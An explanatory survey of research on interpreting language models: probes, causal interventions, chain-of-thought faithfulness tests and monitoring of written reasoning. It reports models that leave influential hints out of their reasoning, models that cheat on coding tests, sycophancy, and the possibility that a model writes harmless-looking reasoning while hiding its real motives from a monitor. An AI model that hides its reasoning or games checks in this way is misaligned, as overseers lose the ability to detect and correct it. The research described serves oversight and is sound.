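# Explaining and Editing How Large Language Models Compute Their Answers

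## Where a language model computes its answer, and what can be read or changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers choose the architecture, the training text and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the model uses to answer a question. Training produces those rules in the form of billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. As a result, developers usually cannot tell how a model arrived at an answer, whether right or wrong.

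Three lines of research examine or change how a language model computes its answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the numbers inside the network compute. Chain-of-thought inspection reads and tests the reasoning text that many models write before their final answer. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge.

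In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continued with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the text alone doesn't show whether the model used the concept of a spider to reach its answer.

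Saying that the model "thinks" of a spider can simply mean that the network computed a representation of a spider and used it to get to 8. Alternatively, the network may have learned a shortcut that goes straight from webs to eight legs, because the two appeared together so often in the training text. Both routes produce the same token, so the answer doesn't show which one the network used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) makes the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways, one robust and the other brittle.

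### From the prompt to the next token

The model's software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The spider prompt has eleven words and probably about as many tokens. For each token, the network looks up a row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. That row, usually several thousand numbers long, is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, describes it as a central wire with every block of the network connected to it. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers.

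Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, also known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the whole update as a sum. For one token position, the vector after layer *l* is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) is the output of the attention block and f(l) that of the feed-forward block. (The network also rescales vectors along the way, a step that most accounts leave out.) Because everything is addition, the vector at the end equals the starting vector plus all that the layers have put in, and researchers can ask how much any one part contributed to the result.

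Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. At every position, each head computes three smaller vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the products into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a head into a unit that determines where to attend and a unit that determines what to transmit. In the spider prompt, the model computes its next token from the last position, the word "is". At the first layer, the vector there holds little more than the identity of that word, so any information about webs, animals or legs has to get there through attention.

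The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original width. Zhang and colleagues explain that many researchers treat the block as a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second adds the content that goes with it. The feed-forward blocks are therefore a natural place to look for a stored fact, such as that spiders have eight legs. This division of labour is a tendency that the architecture does not enforce.

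After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is two points higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable. The software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

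### Text, activations and weights

Someone looking for the spider can look in the text, in the activations or in the weights.

The text is the prompt plus whatever the model writes. With this prompt there is almost nothing to read, since the answer is one token long. If asked to reason first, the model would probably write that spiders spin webs and have eight legs, but that would be a different run. The model takes its own tokens back in as input, so a written "spider" may help produce the "8" that follows. It may also have no effect, with the answer coming instead from unverbalized reasoning, which is computation that affects the answer but does not appear in the written text. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the answer.

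Activations are the vectors the model computes while processing a particular input, including the residual stream. They differ from prompt to prompt and last only until the run ends unless someone records them.

The weights are the numbers that training has fixed. They make up the embedding matrix, the matrices inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the unembedding matrix, and they stay the same for every prompt. The weights hold whatever a model retains about spiders between conversations, unless the surrounding software supplies it again as text.

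Training shapes the weights in stages. Pretraining adjusts them on an enormous body of text so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Later stages do not necessarily overwrite earlier ones. Barez and colleagues report research arguing that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper around existing capabilities, and that further training on unrelated tasks can bring the suppressed behaviour back.

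Customers of a commercial service normally get only the model's text. Reading its activations requires running the model with the right software. Only the developer can do this unless the weights are available to download.

This also separates the three families of methods. Chain-of-thought inspection needs the least access, but it can't reveal anything the model did not write. Mechanistic interpretability works on activations and weights. It includes both locating the parts responsible for a behaviour (diagnosis) and steering them (intervention), which Zhang and colleagues think earlier surveys have not clearly distinguished.

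Unlearning is mainly an intervention to remove something from a model. It explains the model only indirectly, through what changes afterwards or what comes back. Suppose engineers train a model until it fails every question about spiders. If it now fails the legs prompt too, its old answer depended on something the training altered. If it still answers 8, either it never used the concept of a spider to reach that answer or the training missed the relevant knowledge. If a little further training restores everything, the knowledge was probably still in the model.

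### Four things "it found the spider" could mean

A researcher who reports having found the spider may be making any of four claims, and they need increasingly strong evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, for example that one can tell from the activations at some layer that a spider is involved. The usual tool for testing this is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. High accuracy shows only that the information can be read from the activations. As Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may never use it, or the probe may have learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany the property.

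Showing that the model uses the information, a stronger claim, requires changing the representation while leaving the rest alone and checking whether the answer changes. In the spider example, swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5 changed the answer from 8 to 6. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows most clearly that information can be present in a model without being used for the task at hand. They gave the model Spanish passages that never named their language and set it four kinds of task. The word "Spanish" was readable from the activations in all four. They then replaced the internal representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and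 it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text.

The model has to detect the language of a text to continue in the same language, so continuation must use that information. But it doesn't use the particular representation that the researchers swapped. A claim that a model uses some information should therefore specify which representation it uses and for which task.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out what researchers can claim from each kind of result. Their example is a model refusing harmful requests. If activations at some layer correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because another concept held in an earlier layer may influence both the activations and the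 refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there works under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new ways of tricking the model. The top rung concerns what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it went along with. The answer holds only for that run, and applying it to other prompts requires a further model of how the language model's parts interact.

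The next claim is that we know the steps the model takes. For the spider prompt, that would mean knowing which parts of the network get from "webs" to a spider, which parts get from a spider and "legs" to 8, and how the first feed the second. Researchers call such a set of connected parts a circuit. Circuits are hard to isolate, partly because networks seem to pack more concepts into their activations than those vectors have dimensions. They are also hard to confirm. Researchers typically show that removing the circuit changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but Joshi and colleagues object that other explanations may also fit that evidence. Even careful work gets revised. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that had learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an account of the algorithm in 2023, a second called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed another,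 and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

The most demanding claim is that the explanation predicts behaviour in new cases. If the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its legs, "the animal that makes honey" should give 6. A model that gets the animal wrong should give the wrong animal's number of legs, which is a stronger test because the shortcut account gives no reason to expect it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs when they have the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. The subtraction is needed because people can predict that a good model will answer 8 without knowing how it computes the answer.

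An explanation can pass the easier tests and still fail this kind of test. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined attention heads in three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to add and subtract clock times. Switching off five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about six and a half times less likely, while the drop on every other type of question was at most 0.486. Task information could be read from the heads. Restoring the leading head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results make the leading head look like the place where the model selects the operation.

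If the head carried an instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The log-probability of the addition answer did rise, by 1.209, but a control activation from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it more, by 1.338. The head was carrying broad context between prompts, not a specific instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and does not rule out that other parts of these models hold a portable instruction. Still, the fourth test did not support the role that three other kinds of evidence had suggested for this head.

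### Edits for one run and edits that stay

Changes to a model's activations, like changes to its prompt, last only while they are applied. In steering, for example, software adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs, and the old behaviour returns when the vector is left out. Activation changes are therefore useful in experiments, because researchers can run the same prompt with and without them.

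An edit to the weights applies to every later prompt, including untested ones. It needs no extra software and is included in every copy of the model. A researcher can learn something about a single run by swapping "spider" for "ant" during it, but rewriting the weights so that the model says spiders have six legs produces a different model, which may now also be wrong about scorpions. The edit lasts but is not irreversible, because further training changes the weights again.

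Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without raising an error. Anyone who has an open model's weights can also run the model without the vector. An edit to the weights is harder to remove, but its side effects are harder to find than those of a steering vector.

Which method to try first depends on the question and on how much of the model the researcher can access. Methods that take little effort are worth trying. Barez and colleagues note that plain prompting often controls behaviour better than more invasive techniques.

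| Practical question | Method to try first | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model wrote? | Alter or cut the written reasoning and compare answers | Text only |
| Is a concept present inside the model? | Probe, or another readout of activations | Activations |
| Does the answer depend on that concept? | Replace or remove its representation during a run | Activations, with the ability to change them |
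| Which steps led to the answer? | Circuit tracing | Activations and weights |
| How can behaviour be changed for now? | Prompting, then steering | Text only; activations for steering |
| How can one wrong fact be corrected for good? | Knowledge editing: a targeted change to the weights | Weights |
| How can a body of knowledge be removed? | Unlearning, then brief retraining to see whether it returns | Weights, plus examples of what should go and what should stay |
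| Which documents taught the model this? | Training-data attribution: tracing behaviour to training examples | Training data, and for most methods the weights |

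## Testing whether an answer depends on the written reasoning

Anyone who can send text to a model can test its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used questions such as this one from an algebra test: 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four, so what percentage of the population has at least four? Their model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose 7.2% from five options. The written multiplication may have produced the answer, but the network could also have computed 7.2% before writing anything and then produced the same text.

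In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are correct, the answer causally depends on them, and they state every relevant cause of the answer. Under most other definitions, a wrong step that caused a wrong answer would still count as faithful. Most experiments test only one of these conditions, so the same model can look faithful in one experiment and unfaithful in another.

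### Removing or changing the reasoning

The simplest test is to ask for the answer without any reasoning. Lanham's team ran a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. On AQuA, the algebra test, accuracy rose from 28% without reasoning to 43% with it. On easy school science questions, accuracy was 96% either way. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model did not need the reasoning, though the model may still have used it when it was there.

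The team also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer each time. The reasoning changed the final answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions, but on less than 10% in each of three science tasks. How much answers depended on the reasoning was a poor predictor of how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it short changed more answers than on any other task except AQuA.

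A second model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the tested model continued from there. In the television question, 24% became 20%. The tested model then worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it clearly followed the text. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have fixed the mistake without writing down the correction. Barez and colleagues describe such a correction, in which a model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16 and then used the correct value, 13, in the next step.

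Paraphrasing the written reasoning tests whether its exact wording encodes hidden information that the model uses to answer. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks. This makes it unlikely that the tested model relied on information encoded in its choice of words, although rewording could preserve information encoded in the order of the steps.

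Reliance on the written reasoning also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out the reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the 175-billion-weight model. On addition problems, models relied less on the reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. Both results would make sense if a model makes little use of written steps when it can answer a question without them.

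### Replacing the reasoning with filler

A network runs through all its layers again for every token, so extra tokens give it extra computation even if they mean nothing. Lanham's team replaced the reasoning with strings of dots to test whether the extra computation alone would help, and it did not. In 2023 this was good evidence that the model was not doing useful hidden computation while it wrote its reasoning.

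Newer models give a different result. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 frontier models answer without written reasoning, either immediately or after filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it held no information about any particular one. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers, and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on multi-step arithmetic, while GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points on multiplication. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on multi-step arithmetic, is less reliable because the team could not insert the filler directly into that model's answer, which may have skewed the sample. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the multiplications right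 with neither written reasoning nor filler, so it rarely needs to write out such calculations.

The team also told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other multiplications held up. Nothing in the text showed the model checking whether the product was odd. This rule is fairly easy to apply, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are. On two harder rules, filler made almost no difference.

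It is unclear what the models do with the filler. In Qwen3-235B, an open model, the gain depended on the kind of filler, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. In one setting, the gain remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. Those positions could not have been working on that question, so at least part of the benefit came from something else. The gains were small compared with those from real reasoning. Still, a researcher who deletes a chain of thought removes both the words and the computing time that came with them, and needs a run with filler of the same length to separate their effects.

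### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Deleting or rewriting the reasoning can't reveal such omissions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked that position for new questions too, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written explanations never mentioned the pattern.

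Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when one of these hints changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

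Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions from the same two benchmarks. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and a third presented the answer as stolen from the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to the hinted option. This happened 10,276 times across the five hints of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

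| Model | Acknowledged the hint, keywords plus three judges (%) | Acknowledged the hint, Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 | +30.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 | +23.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 | +18.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 | +12.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 | +10.2 |
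| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 | +7.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 | +6.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 | −2.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 | −9.1 |

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's test and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria broader. For the professor hint, Young's two judging methods gave 53.9% and 97.3% on the same answers, so it is hard to rely much on a single figure for any model. The type of hint also mattered. Sonnet 4, as judge, found an acknowledgement in 79.4% of cases with the stolen answer and 35.5% with the supposed earlier answer.

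A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answers would miss about two thirds of these acknowledgements. With GPT-OSS-120B, the user would miss all of them, because the search found a mention in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers.

### A worked hint test

In a made-up example, a model answers 100 four-option questions twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that names a wrong option it did not choose the first time. With the hint, 52 answers stay the same, 40 move to the hinted option and 8 move to one of the other two. The reasoning mentions the hint in 18 of the 40 answers that moved to the hinted option, a raw rate of 45%.

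Some of the 40 answers would have changed anyway, because models often draw tokens at random and any added text can change a close choice. To estimate how many, we can use the 8 answers that switched to the two unhinted options, an average of 4 each. Chance would probably have sent about 4 to the hinted option as well, which leaves about 36 switches due to the hint. If none of the 4 chance switches came with a mention of the hint, the corrected rate is 18/36, or 50%. If all 4 did, it is 14/36, or 39%.

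When the hint is weak, the correction can make the result very uncertain. If only 10 answers move to the hinted option, with 3 mentions and the same drift, then 6 switches are due to the hint, and the true rate of mentioning it could be from 0 to 50%. A second run without the hint would measure the drift more directly. Young used a single unhinted run and counted every switch to the hinted option as influence, but set the models to pick their most probable token, which reduces random changes.

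The test also leaves out the 52 answers that did not change. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67 to 76% of cases. Many models failed to mention the hint in these cases too. They may have omitted something that affected their reasoning, or the hint may have had no effect.

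### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer can make a useful early sentence look useless, because the model has to answer before it does the calculation that the sentence started. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the model finish its reasoning.

For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that started just before it and 100 that started just after it. Many of those that started before the sentence would just restate it, so the researchers kept only the ones whose next sentence had a different meaning. They then measured the sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

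In one test problem, a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily. Sentence 13, in which the model began converting the number to decimal, raised that share sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this change. Across 20 chains of thought, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more on average than those that carried out calculations.

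Resampling keeps the text natural because the model writes every sentence itself, but it takes a lot of compute. The average chain had 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence means generating about 14,400 continuations for a single answer. Resampling can identify a sentence that changed the outcome, but it can't show that the sentence describes the computation behind the change.

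Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied whether a reader could pick out the important steps. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, a reinforcement learning term for the chance of reaching the final answer after the step minus the chance before it. In one geometry problem, two similar-looking steps both raised the possibility of an earlier error. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second, which identified a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, raised it from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

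Such steps are rare. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps on maths problems shifted the chance by more than 0.1. Language models that judged steps from the text alone found few of the ones that did. The best reached about one ninth of the score attainable given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task reached about half the attainable score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20% when it was right.

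Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a hint. On 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, 58% of responses without a hint contained at least one step that mattered to the answer, compared with 15% of responses with a hint. The hint had mostly determined the answer before the reasoning began, whether or not the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

A step can have a low advantage even when the answer depends on it. If a model always writes the same correct calculation, for example, writing it does not change the odds, though the answer may depend on it. Du and colleagues also found that the correct answer was likely from the first step in 61% of responses with thinking mode, up from 24% without it. The continuations behind those figures still included the reasoning, so they show that the model reliably reaches the answer. They do not establish Du and colleagues'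 interpretation that these problems were effectively solved before the response began.

### Unlearning one reasoning step

If a sentence deleted from the written reasoning stated a fact that is also stored in the model's weights, the model may still use that fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore removed the reasoning step from the weights.

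In one study, researchers had a model write its reasoning, then split the text into steps. For each step, they briefly trained a fresh copy of the model to make that step less probable, changing only the second matrix in each feed-forward block, where earlier work suggests that models store facts. They then asked the altered copy the original question and had it answer without any written reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful, meaning that the model had relied on what the step stated. A chain of thought passes their hard test if this training changes the answer for at least one step. Their soft score is the drop in the probability of the original answer, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.35 would give a step a score of 0.45.

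A changed answer means little if the training damaged the model in general, so the team checked for damage. For Llama-3-8B on a set of school science questions, unlearning cut the probability of the targeted step by 43% on average. The model still gave the same answer to 98.3% of other questions from the set, and its MMLU score fell only from 63.9 to 63.8. The unlearning was precise, but a chain passes the hard test if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If stray damage changes 1.7% of answers each time a step is unlearned, up to 17% of ten-step chains could pass by accident.

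A failed test is also ambiguous, because the model may have several ways to reach the same answer or the training may have missed the relevant knowledge. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness. In a human study, people did not find the steps that mattered by this test plausible as explanations. The team used the method only on small models and multiple-choice questions. Because the altered model answers without written reasoning, the test also provides little evidence about problems that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

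### Correct answers with invalid steps

Even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, the steps may not form a valid argument. This is hard to check in ordinary prose, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial school maths problems in which a program records every quantity and how each depends on the others. They trained small models of 124 million weights from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, and every solution in the training data was valid.

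On problems like those in training, nearly every correct answer came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, the model got 58.0% right, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid steps. More than half of the invalid solutions had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. In one problem, each manatee has 18 organs of one type and 21 of another, and the marsh holds 21 manatees. A solution that added 18 to the number of manatees would get the right sum from the wrong quantity, and a quick reader would probably not notice.

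Models trained on scrambled solutions did surprisingly well. With 10% shuffling, the model answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, slightly more than the model trained on clean text, though none of its solutions were valid. Models trained on solutions to entirely different problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. Most of their correct answers were on short problems. On problems with 15 operations, they scored about 20%, not far above the 15% they would have scored by always answering zero.

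Puduppully and colleagues caution that invalid text does not show that the network failed to reason internally, and they did not test whether the text faithfully recorded its computation. Their models are also far smaller than commercial ones. But a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps above it are sound, and that evidence weakens as problems differ more from the training examples.

### The dispute over reasoning as explanation

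Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret a model. They consider this claim especially risky in medicine and autonomous systems. Besides the hint tests and the silent repairs, they cite a model whose description of how it adds numbers doesn't match the method it uses. They support keeping written reasoning for communication, but want causal tests before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

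Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. Any explanation in words has to compress what a network does, so it will omit some influences. They repeated the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then ran other tests on the chains that failed. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases. For Llama-3.2-3B, making the model unlearn a reasoning step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

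They also sampled each response many times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions the hint. If *c* out of *n* samples do, that chance is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, it came close to 90% at 16 samples. This is weaker support than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint only one time in ten will do so at least once in 16 tries about 81% of the time, even though any single response will usually leave it out. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the rate hardly rose for two other types of hint, which they take as a sign that those omissions are different in kind, but a very low rate of mentions would produce much the same result.

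Their best evidence comes from moving text between prompts. They took reasoning that a model had written with the hint in its prompt, but that didn't mention the hint, and placed it after the same question with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer still rose, for all three models and all three sets of questions with the professor hint. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose that answer, because it doesn't mention the hint. Their automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36%, but the results of the dots and unlearning tests held when they kept only texts without any of the hint's words.

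Researchers also disagree about the role of task difficulty. A hint that gives away the answer takes almost no computation to use, so the model doesn't need to write about it. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Scott Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, for the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The older results on algebra and addition fit this view, as does Du's finding that responses to hard competition problems almost always contain at least one step that matters. If the view is right, hint tests measure omissions where they are easiest to make and understate how much the written reasoning reveals about long, difficult work.

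That seems right, but a model that needs to write out a calculation may still leave out some of what influenced it. For example, it could work through a hard problem in full without saying why it favoured one approach. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be useful without matching the internal computation step for step, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

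To settle whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers would need a causal account of how written tokens contribute to the answer, which they have yet to work out. It would have to cover computation that the network finishes before it writes anything and computation that it carries out while writing about something else. Experiments on the text can show that such computation took place, as the filler and hint experiments did, but researchers need access to the activations to identify what the network computed.

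## Monitoring written reasoning, and when it stops being informative

One sentence in a model's reasoning about rewriting the tests may be enough to reveal that it cheated on a coding task, even without a complete account of how it computed the code. Monitorability is researchers' term for how well a reader of the model's reasoning can detect a given property of its behaviour. The reader, called the monitor, is usually a second language model, because people don't have time to read everything a widely used model writes.

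*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses long multiplication to illustrate how monitorability differs from faithfulness. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its written reasoning is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. OpenAI, where the team works, tracks monitorability because it considers complete faithfulness stricter than a safety check needs and perhaps impossible to measure.

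Monitorability depends on what the monitor is looking for and how capable it is. The same text can make it obvious which theorem a model used but give no sign that the model was trying to please the user. A more capable monitor may find evidence that a weaker one misses.

### Text as working memory

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. The model can't complete some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and on others it tends to do so even though it doesn't need to. Different training could remove that tendency, but the need would be harder to remove because it comes from the architecture.

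The argument for necessity rests on the order in which a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, at the current position and earlier ones. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed for an earlier token, but not what layer 30 computed. In a model with 34 layers, such as Gemma 3 4B, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. The next pass starts from that token and can add another 34 layers of computation. Any chain of dependent steps too long for one pass therefore has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. Filler tokens allow more computation in parallel, but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

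This guarantees only that some of the information the model uses is in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to understand the text by default, because models learn from human writing. They accept that a model could write reasoning that looks harmless and leave out the incriminating part. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

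*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests whether reasoning that a model needs can still omit key factors behind its answer. Its score requires the reasoning to be monitorable only where the model needed it to reach the answer. The monitor has to judge whether a particular attribute was among the key factors. The paper reports failures even under this condition. The working-memory argument still holds, since the model did have to write something, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will include the factor the monitor is looking for.

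### Three kinds of test and one score

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them. They are of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.
- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
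- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check in the output, such as code that games its tests. The monitor has to predict that behaviour from the reasoning.

The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Suppose a model attempts 100 coding tasks and cheats on 40 of them. The monitor flags 32 of the 40 and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 honest attempts. Its true positive rate is 32/40 = 0.80, its true negative rate is 54/60 = 0.90, and g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that flags every attempt or none of them scores 0, and random guessing gets at most 0.25 on average. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because if the model cheated on only 5 of 100 tasks, a monitor that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time.

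Intervention evaluations must also estimate how many answers the hint caused, because nobody can tell which individual answers it caused. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 with it. The hint raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.8, a total effect of 0.6. Therefore, at least 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint depended on it, about 18 of the 24.

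*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores the monitor in this case by dividing the share of hinted answers it flagged by that minimum share and capping the result at 1. A monitor that flags 15 of the 24 scores 0.625/0.75, or about 0.83. One that flags any 18 scores 1, even if some of them are the wrong ones. A monitor that flags all 24 also scores 1, which is why the true negative rate matters.

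### Reasoning length, reinforcement learning and model size

In December 2025, OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The clearest exception to the good results was very low monitorability on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

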